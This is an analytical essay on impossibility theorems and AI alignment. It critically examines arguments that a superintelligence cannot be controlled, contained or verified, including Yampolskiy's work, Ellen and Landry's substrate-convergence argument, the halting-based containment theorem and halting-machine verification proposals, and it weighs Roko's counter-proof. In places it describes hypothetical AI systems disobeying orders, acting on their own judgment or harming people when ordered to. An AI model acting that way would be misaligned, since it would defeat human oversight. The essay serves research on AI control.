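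The proof uses a program that contains a long random password, a long random reply and a secret. If a user enters the password, the program prints the reply. If the user enters another program instead, it tests whether that program answers the password with the reply and, if so, prints the secret. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can run it with itself as the input and read the secret. Someone with only query access doesn't know the password or the reply, so they have essentially no chance of writing a program that passes the test.

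Nobody would write such a program except to prove a theorem, so the result has little bearing on ordinary software. For some simple and useful programs, such as ones that check a password, cryptographers have achieved strict obfuscation under suitable assumptions. But the theorem does rule out the single tool people wanted that would protect any program.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell in a feasible amount of time which of them an obfuscated version came from. The program that reveals its own secret doesn't rule this out, because every program with the same outputs reveals the same secret. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed a candidate construction in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build such an obfuscator from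 well-studied assumptions.

### Privacy in published statistics

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Cynthia Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can guarantee this. Suppose a stalker knows that Anna is five centimetres shorter than the average woman in her country. The stalker can then work out her height from the average published in a survey, even if she did not take part.

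A database that publishes nothing meets Dalenius's goal, so Dwork's theorem has to assume that the database is useful. The result is then hard to avoid. Allowing some slack doesn't help much, because an average rounded to the nearest centimetre still reveals Anna's height fairly precisely. Considering a narrower class of databases doesn't help much either, because people learn something new from any database worth publishing.

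The theorem also applies to things people rightly value. A study showing that smoking causes cancer tells an insurer something about every customer who smokes, and few people would ban the study for that reason. Dwork took this kind of overreach as evidence that the goal was wrong. Anna's participation made no difference to what the stalker learned, so protecting her record could not have helped. She proposed differential privacy, which limits how much the published results can depend on any one person's record. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let K be the procedure that produces the published output. Then for every set S of possible outputs,

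Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any output. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so an output with a 20% chance if Anna stays out can have at most about a 22.1% chance if she takes part. If ε is 0, no record can affect the output. Since changing records one by one can turn any database into any other of the same size, they must all give the same distribution of outputs, which makes the statistics useless. A small positive ε avoids this, and a statistician can achieve it by adding random noise to the results.

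### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that unknown properties, called hidden variables, settle each result in advance, much as the exact way a coin is thrown settles how it lands. In 1932, John von Neumann published what physicists widely took to be a proof that hidden variables are impossible.

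One of von Neumann's assumptions was that if a quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even if no experiment can measure those two together. This rule holds in quantum mechanics. But von Neumann also applied it to hypothetical groups of particles whose hidden variables are all the same. Every particle in such a group gives the same result, so the average is that result, and the rule then requires the individual results to add up in the same way.

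The values of two quantities can't always add up to the value of their sum, as *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) explains with the spin of an electron. In suitable units, measuring the spin in either the x or the y direction gives +1 or −1. Measuring the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as their sum gives +√2 or −√2, about ±1.41. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2.

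John Bell objected in 1966 that the assumption is arbitrary. The three measurements need different experiments, and quantum mechanics requires only their averages over the whole mixture to add up, not their individual results. For example, suppose the x spin is certain to be +1. The y spin then averages 0, and the sum averages 1 because about 85% of its results are +√2 and the rest are −√2. The averages add up, but the individual results never do, because the x and y results are each +1 or −1 and can't add up to ±√2.

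The philosopher Grete Hermann had made essentially the same objection in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. She charged von Neumann with assuming "a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven", which is what the circularity test checks for. The circularity was easy to miss because the assumption held for every quantum state that physicists had studied. It was unjustified only for the hypothetical states that the theorem was about.

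Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, writes that after von Neumann's proof the search for hidden-variable models largely stopped for over a decade, in part because of his authority. Then in 1952 David Bohm published a complete deterministic theory.

Del Santo also describes a simpler argument that failed in a similar way. A filter at an angle φ to a photon's polarization lets the photon through with probability cos²φ. In 1943, the mathematician Edmund Whittaker imagined that each photon carries a hidden instruction to pass or not. If someone turns the filter while the photons are in flight, the instructions stay the same, yet a different fraction gets through. Whittaker concluded that no hidden variable could explain this.

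Erwin Schrödinger saw that the argument's flaw was allowing only two instructions. In a reply he never published, he gave each photon a random number between 0 and 1 and let it pass if the number was at least sin²φ. At φ = 30° the threshold is 0.25, so 75% of the photons pass, and at 60° it is 0.75, so 25% pass. Schrödinger was not a determinist and only wanted to show that the argument failed. The mathematician Henry Piaggio, who took part in the public debate, warned that such proofs show at best that "the impossibility holds for the problem as formulated".

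Some have since defended von Neumann. Bub argues that the proof excludes an important class of theories, in which measurements reveal properties that particles already had and those properties are related as quantum mechanics says. Bohm's theory is outside this class. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle is at rest in a box, but an experimenter who measures its momentum finds it moving, because the measurement changes its motion. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude every possible hidden variable.

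Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reject this defence. Bub treats the rule about averages as defining the sum of quantities that nobody can measure together, and a definition can't be false. Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines such sums, so the rule about averages is an extra claim, which a hidden-variable theory can drop without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. They also point out that von Neumann concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" if anything other than chance lay behind it, and that he blamed other assumptions without considering the rule about averages.

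Mermin and Schack seem right about what von Neumann overlooked, and Bub is right that the proof excludes something. Both sides accept that it doesn't rule out Bohm's theory. Bell repaired the theorem by requiring the rule about averages only for quantities that an experiment can measure together. His version still rules out a large class of hidden-variable theories, though it doesn't cover the simplest quantum systems.

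### Is the value in the conclusion or the assumptions?

Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that scientists have often misread such results. A no-go theorem in physics derives a contradiction from several ingredients: a goal, some physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework used in the proof. Scientists must give up at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which. They tend to give up the goal, because the other ingredients look like established physics.

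Dardashti's main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unify the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particles. The theorem seemed to show that the two could only exist side by side, and it ended most of this work. Within a few years, three groups had combined them in what is now called supersymmetry, using a more general kind of algebra than Coleman and Mandula had assumed. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood, at first, as "go theorems", which show researchers what they might change to reach the goal.

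His own example doesn't fully support this. None of the three groups was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. The decisive assumption was implicit, so reading the theorem could hardly have led anyone to it. Dardashti also lists other no-go theorems that physicists eventually got around, but a list of successes doesn't show how often this is possible. The consensus theorem is a better example of a go theorem, because Fischer and his co-authors stated their assumptions about timing openly and suggested relaxing them.

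Sometimes the right response to an impossibility theorem is to give up the goal. After Dwork's theorem, it was sensible to stop pursuing Dalenius's version of privacy, since the only other option was to stop publishing useful statistics. Similarly, few people would respond to Turing's halting theorem by changing the definition of an algorithm, so its main lesson is the conclusion itself, that looking for a universal halting test is pointless.

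The same theorem can also matter for one purpose and not for another. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, makes this point about a later theorem of Bell's, which rules out explanations of quantum mechanics in which distant events cannot influence each other instantly. This is a striking result about nature, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from reproducing quantum statistics on an ordinary computer, because the computer's parts can send each other signals.

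Nancy Lynch, who co-authored both the consensus theorem and the CAP proof, observed in a 1989 survey quoted in *What good are impossibility results* that most developers keep trying even after someone proves that their aim is impossible. She attributed this to the flexibility they usually have in their goals, but a developer with no flexibility should stop.

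## Could it be proved that no safe superintelligence can exist?

Some people claim that no aligned superintelligence is possible, whoever builds it and however long they take. This non-existence claim is very hard to prove because it covers designs nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky warned that anyone who calls friendly AI (an older name for aligned AI) impossible "dares to quantify over every possible mind design", so a single counterexample would prove them wrong. Yampolskiy (2022) quotes this warning in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* and then attempts a proof.

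### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He distinguishes four kinds of control and claims to prove that none of them can guarantee both safety and control. He illustrates them with a self-driving car and the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and drives to the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

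His argument against explicit control is to give the system the order "Disobey!" If the system obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. To see exactly what this refutes, let sat(c) be the set of behaviours that would carry out order c, and let b(c) be what the system does when it receives c. Explicit control requires

∀c: b(c) ∈ sat(c).

For "Stop the car!", sat(c) contains every behaviour in which the car stops at once. But if "Disobey!" refers to itself, a behaviour carries it out exactly when it doesn't, so no set can be sat(c). Therefore, no system obeys every sentence a person could say.

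Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle". The impossible order also defeats the requirement, without any paradox, because its sat(c) is empty. If we consider only orders that some behaviour would carry out, neither example matters. A car could obey "stop", "turn left" and "go home" every time, and answer "Disobey!" with an error message, without putting anyone in danger.

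The argument also implies that very simple machines are unsafe. A lamp with three buttons, labelled "on", "off" and "do not do what this button orders", cannot obey the third, but adding that button doesn't make the lamp dangerous. Yampolskiy writes that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". By his own argument, adding a "Disobey!" button would make that false.

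He doesn't want explicit control anyway, partly because of paradoxical orders, so it is not a necessary condition for alignment.

A less exotic order gives a more useful result. Suppose a passenger orders a self-driving car to hit a pedestrian. The car can't obey without causing harm. So if people might order harm, no system can both obey every order and never cause harm. Yampolskiy makes this point as well, and it rules out a promise that a careless company might make. But it applies equally to an ordinary car with a steering wheel. Engineers deal with that by giving up a little obedience, for example by fitting brakes that can override the driver.

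Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by considering Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He argues that people today would reject the values of these improved humans, so the AI would have to force those values on people or replace them. The improved humans might even decide that nobody should have children. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since otherwise it would not be very useful.

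That last step is wrong, because a superintelligence could share people's values and still be useful by knowing more about how to achieve them. A harbour pilot, for example, can want exactly what the captain wants and still help, because the pilot knows where the rocks are. The rest of the argument shows that one proposal might end badly, but not that every system with delegated control would.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises between the two extremes. But showing that both ends of a range are bad doesn't show that the middle is bad too. A bath is too cold at 5°C and too hot at 60°C, but many temperatures in between are fine.

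He also focuses on superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for the hardest case would cover the easier ones. This is a good reason to look for a solution there, but a proof that the hardest case has no solution wouldn't show that the easier ones have none.

Yampolskiy's supporting evidence includes the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's observation that a regulator responding to errors can't be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing to respond to. A thermostat, for example, has to let a room cool slightly before it turns on the heating, but the change is too small to bother most people.

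He also quotes a short "theorem" that the global control problem has no solution. If someone proved an AI safe, somebody else could copy the program, strip out its safety features and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. The argument is a good reason to worry about theft and misuse, but it assumes that a safe AI exists.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. If full predictability is impossible, then so is complete control, even of a system that meets every safety requirement. But a system can be safe without being fully predictable, as the example of the motor with a provable speed limit showed.

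### Machines that change the world by accident

Remmelt Ellen, whose minimal definition of alignment concerned human survival, and the philosopher Forrest Landry make a more substantial argument. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry, any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life. *Substrate Needs Convergence* attributes this to evolutionary pressure, which gradually changes the machines in ways that help them expand, until Earth is uninhabitable.

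Suppose a fully automated factory makes two versions of a cooling fan, and one gives off a vapour that slows rust. Machines near that fan last longer, including the machines that make it, so over the years that version becomes more common. If the vapour is poisonous to people, the air grows steadily more toxic, even though no machine aimed at that.

This differs from the better-known worry that an AI would seek power or resources as a means to its goals. According to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, power-seeking comes from optimisation inside the system, whereas here selection acts on the system's parts from outside. The argument is therefore supposed to apply even to an AGI with good goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, takes its title from this idea, though its author doesn't say whether the argument is correct.

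Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* defines the main terms, and each definition limits what a proof could exclude.

| Term | Ellen's definition | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Steering a system towards desired states by repeatedly sensing, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting | A design that never produces the dangerous effect in the first place |
| AGI | Learning machinery that can operate, maintain and reproduce its parts without people | An AI that needs people for repairs or spare parts |
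| Staying safe | A guaranteed upper limit on the chance of causing human extinction in the long term | Harms short of extinction |

Ellen concludes from uncontainability that nobody can establish a valid guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below a reasonable limit, which is close to the certification claim. He also concludes from convergence that the probability of extinction approaches 1 over time, which is the non-existence claim for self-sufficient machines.

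The argument depends on four empirical premises:

1. A control system can track and correct only a small share of the effects that its parts have on their surroundings.
2. Some of the uncorrected effects help the parts that cause them to last or multiply.
3. The conditions that favour artificial parts are different from the ones people need.
4. The machines keep going, without people choosing their parts, for long enough that these effects add up.

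The first premise is surely true, but it is also true of a thermostat, which has almost no control over how individual air molecules move and still keeps the room warm. Safety depends on whether the system can correct the lethal effects. Ellen recognises this, writing that all control is incomplete and that the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. A proof would have to compare the two quantitatively.

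For example, suppose the machines produce a million new side effects each year, and one in a million would eventually kill everyone if nothing corrected it. If the control system misses one in a thousand of the lethal ones, a lethal effect gets through about once in a thousand years. If it misses one in a billion, this happens about once in a billion years. The premises are compatible with either miss rate.

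The third premise has a gap too. Ellen points out that computer hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can. But a camera that works anywhere between −20°C and 50°C doesn't need to be kept at either extreme. The argument requires that machines do better in conditions that kill people, by enough that selection favours those conditions. Cold, dry air without oxygen might well suit many machines, but whether it does is an engineering question that logic can't settle.

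Convergence also requires a claim about how the risk changes over time. Let r_k be the risk that AGI causes extinction in century k, assuming people have survived until then. The chance that they survive every century is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

This product is zero if the risk stays constant, as in the one-in-a-million example. But suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. The risks then add up to 2%, so the chance of surviving all of them is at least 98%. Ellen and Landry must therefore show that some risk always remains and that it can't fall fast enough to keep the chance of survival above zero. Yudkowsky described a similar requirement for an impossibility proof. Such a proof might show, for instance, that no AI can modify itself many times with knowably stable aims and a low cumulative chance of failure.

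One commenter asked Ellen why his conclusion was logically necessary, since the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that robots deciding to do something is explicit planning, whereas his argument is about physical effects that the machines usually don't track. His reply explains why good plans might fail, but it doesn't show that they must.

Another commenter on *The Control Problem* expected a single aligned AI to become dominant and to refrain from serving the needs of its own hardware, because it would see that doing so would kill people. *The convergent dynamic we missed* answers that no internal feedback loop could correct the possible external ones. Each side assumes its own answer to whether an aligned AI could resist the selection pressure. Deciding between them would require estimating how strong that pressure is compared with the AI's ability to correct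 it.

A third objection concerned Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*. A reader took its argument to depend on people having nothing useful to offer the machines, and replied that this restates the ordinary alignment problem. An AI that cared about people wouldn't need them to be useful, just as people keep cats that never catch a mouse. Landry and Ellen's argument about selection is stronger than this economic one because it doesn't depend on what the AI cares about.

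Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't cover every superintelligence. Ellen says it would apply only to a limited extent, if at all, to bioengineered creatures that do the work of advanced AI. He also notes that people build aeroplanes and can choose designs that suit human needs. People could likewise choose the design of a superintelligence whose parts they make and replace. Ellen expects automation to push people out of that role, and he may be right, but this is a forecast rather than a proof.

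Ellen has denied claiming a mathematical proof. He says Landry worked in a different kind of formal notation, which few alignment researchers have had time to learn. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research programme that would establish limits on control, then identify dangerous dynamics beyond those limits, and finally derive impossibility theorems from them.

The most direct attempt at the mathematics is *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project whose collaborators included Ellen, Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future. According to its description, nobody had yet proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises. The title presumably refers to hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that the practical way to find the output is to run them. If an AGI's effects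 on the world were like that, nobody could simulate them in advance. However, a standard hash function always produces output of the same length, so a process can be unpredictable in its details and still have some guaranteed properties.

One sceptical commenter expected the collaboration to produce a valid theorem that was only slightly relevant to AI, because its premises would be too strong. Even a relevant theorem of this kind would prove uncontainability but not convergence.

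### A proof of the opposite

In 2024, a LessWrong user named Roko offered a proof that an aligned superintelligence is possible. The proof is nonconstructive, meaning that it is supposed to show that something exists without showing how to find it. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Consider only the states of the world that people could bring about by following instructions of limited length. There are finitely many such instructions, so there are finitely many such states.
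2. If people's preferences rank these states, at least one is the best.
3. Some pattern of responses to incoming information would lead to that state.
4. A finite table can list these responses, and a finite circuit can carry out any finite table.
5. A computational process that achieves the best possible outcome is a superintelligence, so some circuit is an aligned superintelligence.

The fourth step is true, but it allows circuits too large to build. A table with a row for every possible 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ rows. That is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

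Commenters mostly attacked the fifth step. One parodied it by supposing that we somehow achieve the best outcome, calling whatever achieved it "a superintelligence", and concluding that superintelligence can achieve the best outcome. The parody is fair, because if the best reachable world were one in which people ignored the machine, a circuit that did nothing would count as a superintelligence under Roko's definition. People who doubt that superintelligence can be safe mean something far more capable than any human, and the proof doesn't show that the table is that capable.

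The same commenter asked whether the table could physically exist. If the world has N possible states, there are 2^N functions that assign yes or no to each state, so three states give eight functions. Because there are more functions than states, some functions have no physical state that implements them. Roko replied that the claim was only that the function exists. This defends the proof but weakens its conclusion, because a function can exist in mathematics even if nobody could build a machine that computes it.

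Real computers also take time and give off heat. Someone pointed out that an aligned machine has to answer correctly soon enough to be useful, and that its side effects are part of the world it is meant to improve. Roko replied that a mathematical object doesn't have these problems, and that a compressed approximation of the table would give off less waste heat than a team of human advisers. But the approximation is a different machine, and the table's existence is no evidence that the approximation would work.

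Others doubted the proof's assumption that the physical world is finite and computable. Roko defended it by citing physical limits on how much information fits in a region of space. A commenter replied that a limit on information doesn't show that every physical process is computable. The commenter also objected that people want the world to stay good, not just to reach one good state. Roko said the same proof would work for processes, which seems right for processes of limited length.

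That exchange ended with an informal argument that the commenter found more convincing. A very capable system should be capable of restraint, so it could avoid making things notably worse by choosing not to act. This is probably true, but a switched-off computer would also avoid making things notably worse.

### Simulated people

Simulated people, which a LessWrong commenter proposed in reply to Jeffs, are a better counterexample. Wise and decent people already exist, so there is no need to redefine superintelligence or assume that an unknown table has the right entries. If a computer could simulate such people accurately at 10,000 times normal speed, they could do a year's work in about 53 minutes.

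The example still depends on assumptions about psychology. If someone outside took a minute to reply, the wait would feel like a week to the simulated people. They would live through 100,000 years in a decade of ordinary time, and nobody knows whether their values would stay the same or whether they would handle so much power well. Ellen and Landry's argument would also apply to them if their hardware could maintain itself without people.

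Roko later gave a more careful version. It assumes that every person could have an artificial copy whose outputs no test can distinguish from the person's, even a test that uses 10³⁵ computing operations. Roko imagines replacing everyone who runs the world with copies, one at a time. If any replacement made a noticeable difference to the world, the world would be a test that distinguishes the copy from the person, which contradicts the assumption. So the copies would govern just as people do now, which meets one of Roko's definitions of alignment.

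But small differences could add up. Suppose each replacement raises the chance of a nuclear war by one in a hundred billion, which no realistic test would detect. After eight billion replacements, the chance could be eight percentage points higher. To prevent this, the copies would have to be much more accurate than the assumption requires. And if people would have started a nuclear war anyway, an AI aligned in this sense would probably start one too.

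Roko's other definition requires the AI to do as well as the best possible team of up to ten billion people. This is much closer to what people want from a superintelligence. To build such an AI from copies of people, developers would need to know how to make the copies, whom to copy and how to organise them, none of which follows from the fact that a good team is possible.

An existence proof alone therefore gives developers little practical help. Someone who forgets the six-digit code to a safe knows that one of a million codes will open it, and can try them in turn. Nobody can search for an aligned superintelligence that way, because there are far too many candidates and trying the wrong one might kill everyone. Yampolskiy's theorem rules out a machine that obeys every sentence, which nobody needs, and Roko's first proof shows at most that a table exists that nobody could build. Neither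 gives a developer a reason to change plans. *AGI Ruin* explicitly does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, so even a flawless existence proof would not resolve any of the difficulties on Yudkowsky's list.

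## Does undecidability show that alignment cannot be checked?

Even if an aligned superintelligence existed, people might be unable to tell that it was aligned. The best-known argument that they could not tell starts from Turing's halting problem and is only a few lines long.

### Run this computation, then do harm

Suppose a program called Halt could always report correctly, in finite time, whether any given program stops on any given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halt reports that it would stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt reports that it would run forever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt reports it will do. Halt is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

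Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, turn this into a theorem about harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always reports correctly, in finite time, whether a given program will harm people on a given input.
2. Take any computation T and any input I. Write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam.
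3. Running T on I harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly if T stops on I.
4. Apply Harm to the new program. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument works for any kind of harm that a program can do in a finite time, and for harmless actions too. If we replace opening the dam with printing the letter Q, the same steps prove that no algorithm can determine which programs will ever print a Q.

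Henry Rice published the general version in 1953. Let P be a non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning that some programs have P, others lack it, and whether a program has it depends only on the program's output for each input. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has P.

The proof follows the same pattern. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Let q be a program that has P, and consider a new program that runs T on I and then behaves exactly like q. The new program has P if T stops, and lacks P if T never stops, because it then never outputs anything. An algorithm that could tell whether any program has P would therefore solve the halting problem.

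Alfonseca and colleagues describe the theorem as applying to any property that some programs have and others lack. This is too broad, because the theorem concerns only what programs compute. For example, some programs have fewer than 1,000 instructions and others don't, but anyone can check whether a program does by counting its instructions.

Both proofs assume that the algorithm must judge every program, including programs written to defeat it, so they don't rule out an algorithm that sometimes answers "I don't know". They also assume that programs have unlimited time and memory. If every program had to finish within an hour, an algorithm could run each one in isolation for an hour and see what happened. Finally, they require exact verdicts about exact behaviour. A program that does harm only after a trillion years of calculation counts as harmful, even though no computer will run that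 long.

### What would it mean to contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A machine sealed in a room is not "contained" in this sense, because the room blocks harmless actions too. The theorem therefore rules out a control strategy that stops every harmful action and permits every harmless one, but a strategy that also stops some harmless actions is still possible.

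So far the theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be only one of them. To connect the two, the paper assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any other program and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people. These assumptions are not enough. A machine could simulate any program on request and print the result, while its own code never uses the harmful instruction. It would satisfy both assumptions, but a quick look at its code would show that it will never carry out that instruction.

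The proof works for a machine that follows every order, including "run this computation, then do harm". No algorithm can tell, for every order, whether that machine will harm people. But we can tell without one that the machine is not aligned, because it harms people when told to. An aligned machine would refuse the order whether or not the computation ever stops.

The paper also dismisses formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required. Its reason is that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, such as ones that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. But such a language can also express simple programs, and a Python program that prints "hello" is easy to verify. Programs that could help with epidemics or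 poverty may be much harder to verify, or impossible, but that depends on the programs and doesn't follow from undecidability.

To show how hard small programs can be to analyse, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. The best five-state program known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 there were about 40 others that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is undecidable. These tiny programs took decades to understand, which supports the view that arbitrary programs are hard to analyse. But nobody had designed them to be easy to analyse, and engineers can design their own programs that way.

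The paper ends by noting that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that it is not obvious whether the same practical confidence could extend to a superintelligence. That seems right, but the theorem applies equally to phone apps and superintelligence, so any reason to worry more about superintelligence must come from something other than the theorem.

### Does it help if the machine always stops?

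Melo and colleagues accept that the general problem is undecidable and propose that AI systems should always halt. The title of their 2025 journal version claims that machines that halt "resolve" the undecidability of alignment.

They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and always reports whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every possible input. If the system always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment is then decidable, although they admit that checking every input is impractical.

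Guaranteed halting does not by itself make a program's other properties decidable. Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. For any computation T and input I, there is a program that receives a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and answers 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it answers 0 to every number if and only if T never stops on I. No algorithm can therefore tell which always-halting programs always answer 0. The claim by Melo and colleagues that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Having finitely many inputs is not enough without guaranteed halting, because the proof about harm needs only one input for each program.

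Halting also doesn't prevent harm, since a program that opens a dam and then stops meets the halting requirement. Melo and colleagues concede that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and say it only makes alignment checkable.

They also describe a less demanding design, in which the judge inspects each output while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the judge approves. Nobody has to analyse the AI, because the combined system meets the judge's standard whatever the AI computes. An AI that never halts gives no output, so halting affects whether the system is useful but not whether its outputs meet the standard.

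This design relies on the judge to decide which outputs are acceptable. A judge is easy to write if the outputs are chess moves and the only requirement is that they are legal. But if the AI writes software, and an output is acceptable only if the software never does harm, then by the halting reduction no judge can always give the right answer. A cautious judge can still reject all harmful software if it is allowed to reject some harmless software too.

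The judge must also look at more than one output at a time, because a judge that approves any bank transfer below $1,000 will approve a thousand transfers of $900. Melo and colleagues recognise a related problem with agents that use a language model repeatedly. The model halts each time, but the agent might not, and a judge that checks single outputs doesn't check what the agent does overall.

Their other suggestion, building systems from verified parts, works well for halting, because a finite chain of steps that each stop will also stop. Other properties don't always carry over. Suppose one component reads patients' records and passes them on, and the next emails whatever it receives to a mailing list. Neither leaks a record by itself, but together they do. Melo and colleagues therefore require operations that preserve the property in question. For alignment, someone would have to prove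 that every permitted way of combining the parts keeps the system aligned, and a proof that the system halts helps little with that.

### What can evidence confirm?

Pérez-Acle gives a more careful account of what undecidability rules out. He imagines an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, can read the code and can take as long as it likes. He considers three rules separately:

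- **Safety.** The program never performs a specified forbidden act, which he calls opening the safe. If B(p, t) means that program p has opened the safe within t steps, the rule is ∀t: ¬B(p, t).
- **Confidentiality.** The program publishes the same thing whichever of two secrets it receives. If Out(p, h) is everything p ever publishes when the secret is h, the rule is Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1).
- **Response.** The program eventually answers every request. If A(p, n, t) means that p has answered request n within t steps, the rule is ∀n ∃t: A(p, n, t).

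The gatekeeper uses rulebooks in which every verdict needs a certificate. For example, the number of steps a program takes to open the safe is a certificate that the program is unsafe, because anyone can run it for that many steps and see the safe open. A group of programs is confirmable if some rulebook has a certificate for every program in the group and for no others. If a program has no certificate, the gatekeeper may search for one forever.

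His first theorem shows which groups are confirmable:

| Rule | Can a gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can a gatekeeper confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

A gatekeeper who simulates an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, but no method can confirm every safe program. For example, the program "run T on I, then open the safe" is safe exactly if T never stops on I. If every safe program had a certificate that the gatekeeper could check, the gatekeeper could search for this program's certificate while also running T on I. Eventually either the certificate would turn up or T would stop, so the gatekeeper would learn whether T stops on I, which no algorithm can determine for every T and I.

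Confidentiality is harder because even leaks can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but runs T on I first if the secret is 1. If T stops, the program publishes a 0 either way and nothing leaks. If T never stops, the program publishes a 0 only when the secret is 0, which leaks the secret. Confirming the leak would mean confirming that T never stops.

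This result depends on an observer who can't measure time. An observer with a clock would see that one version publishes later than the other, so the program would leak in both cases. In general, when the observer can measure time, a difference shows up at some definite moment, so a leak can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle notes that a different observer would change how hard confidentiality is to check.

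Suppose we want to check whether a program responds to every request. A program can ignore what the request says, run T on I, and then answer. It fails to respond exactly if T never stops on I, so nobody can confirm every failure. Another program can run T on I for n steps when it receives request n, and answer only if T hasn't stopped by then. It answers every request exactly if T never stops on I, so nobody can confirm every success. A deadline would make failures easy to confirm. If a company promises to reply within 24 hours, one customer who has waited 25 hours without a reply is enough to show that it broke its promise.

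Allowing the gatekeeper to make random errors doesn't help. Suppose it flips coins and, for each program, has at least a two-thirds chance of giving the right verdict. Someone could simulate it on every sequence of flips, increasing the length until one verdict has more than half the total probability. That verdict must be right, because the wrong one never has more than a one-third chance. This procedure would be a gatekeeper that is always right, which the theorem rules out.

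### Rules that a finite record can settle

The second theorem in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* applies to groups of programs whose membership depends only on visible behaviour. Such a group is confirmable if and only if an algorithm can list finite records such that the programs in the group are exactly those whose behaviour matches at least one record. Each record contains the beginning of a program's visible behaviour on a finite number of inputs.

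"Opens the safe" passes this test because a record that ends with the safe opening proves that the program opened it. "Never opens the safe" fails because the program might open it after the record ends. "Answers every request" fails because no finite record includes every request.

Any rule about visible behaviour that permits some programs and forbids others must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Nobody can fully confirm that a program belongs to the same group as this silent one, because every other program looks the same as the silent one until it does something visible. The silent program obeys a rule never to open the safe, so nobody can fully confirm that a program complies with that rule.

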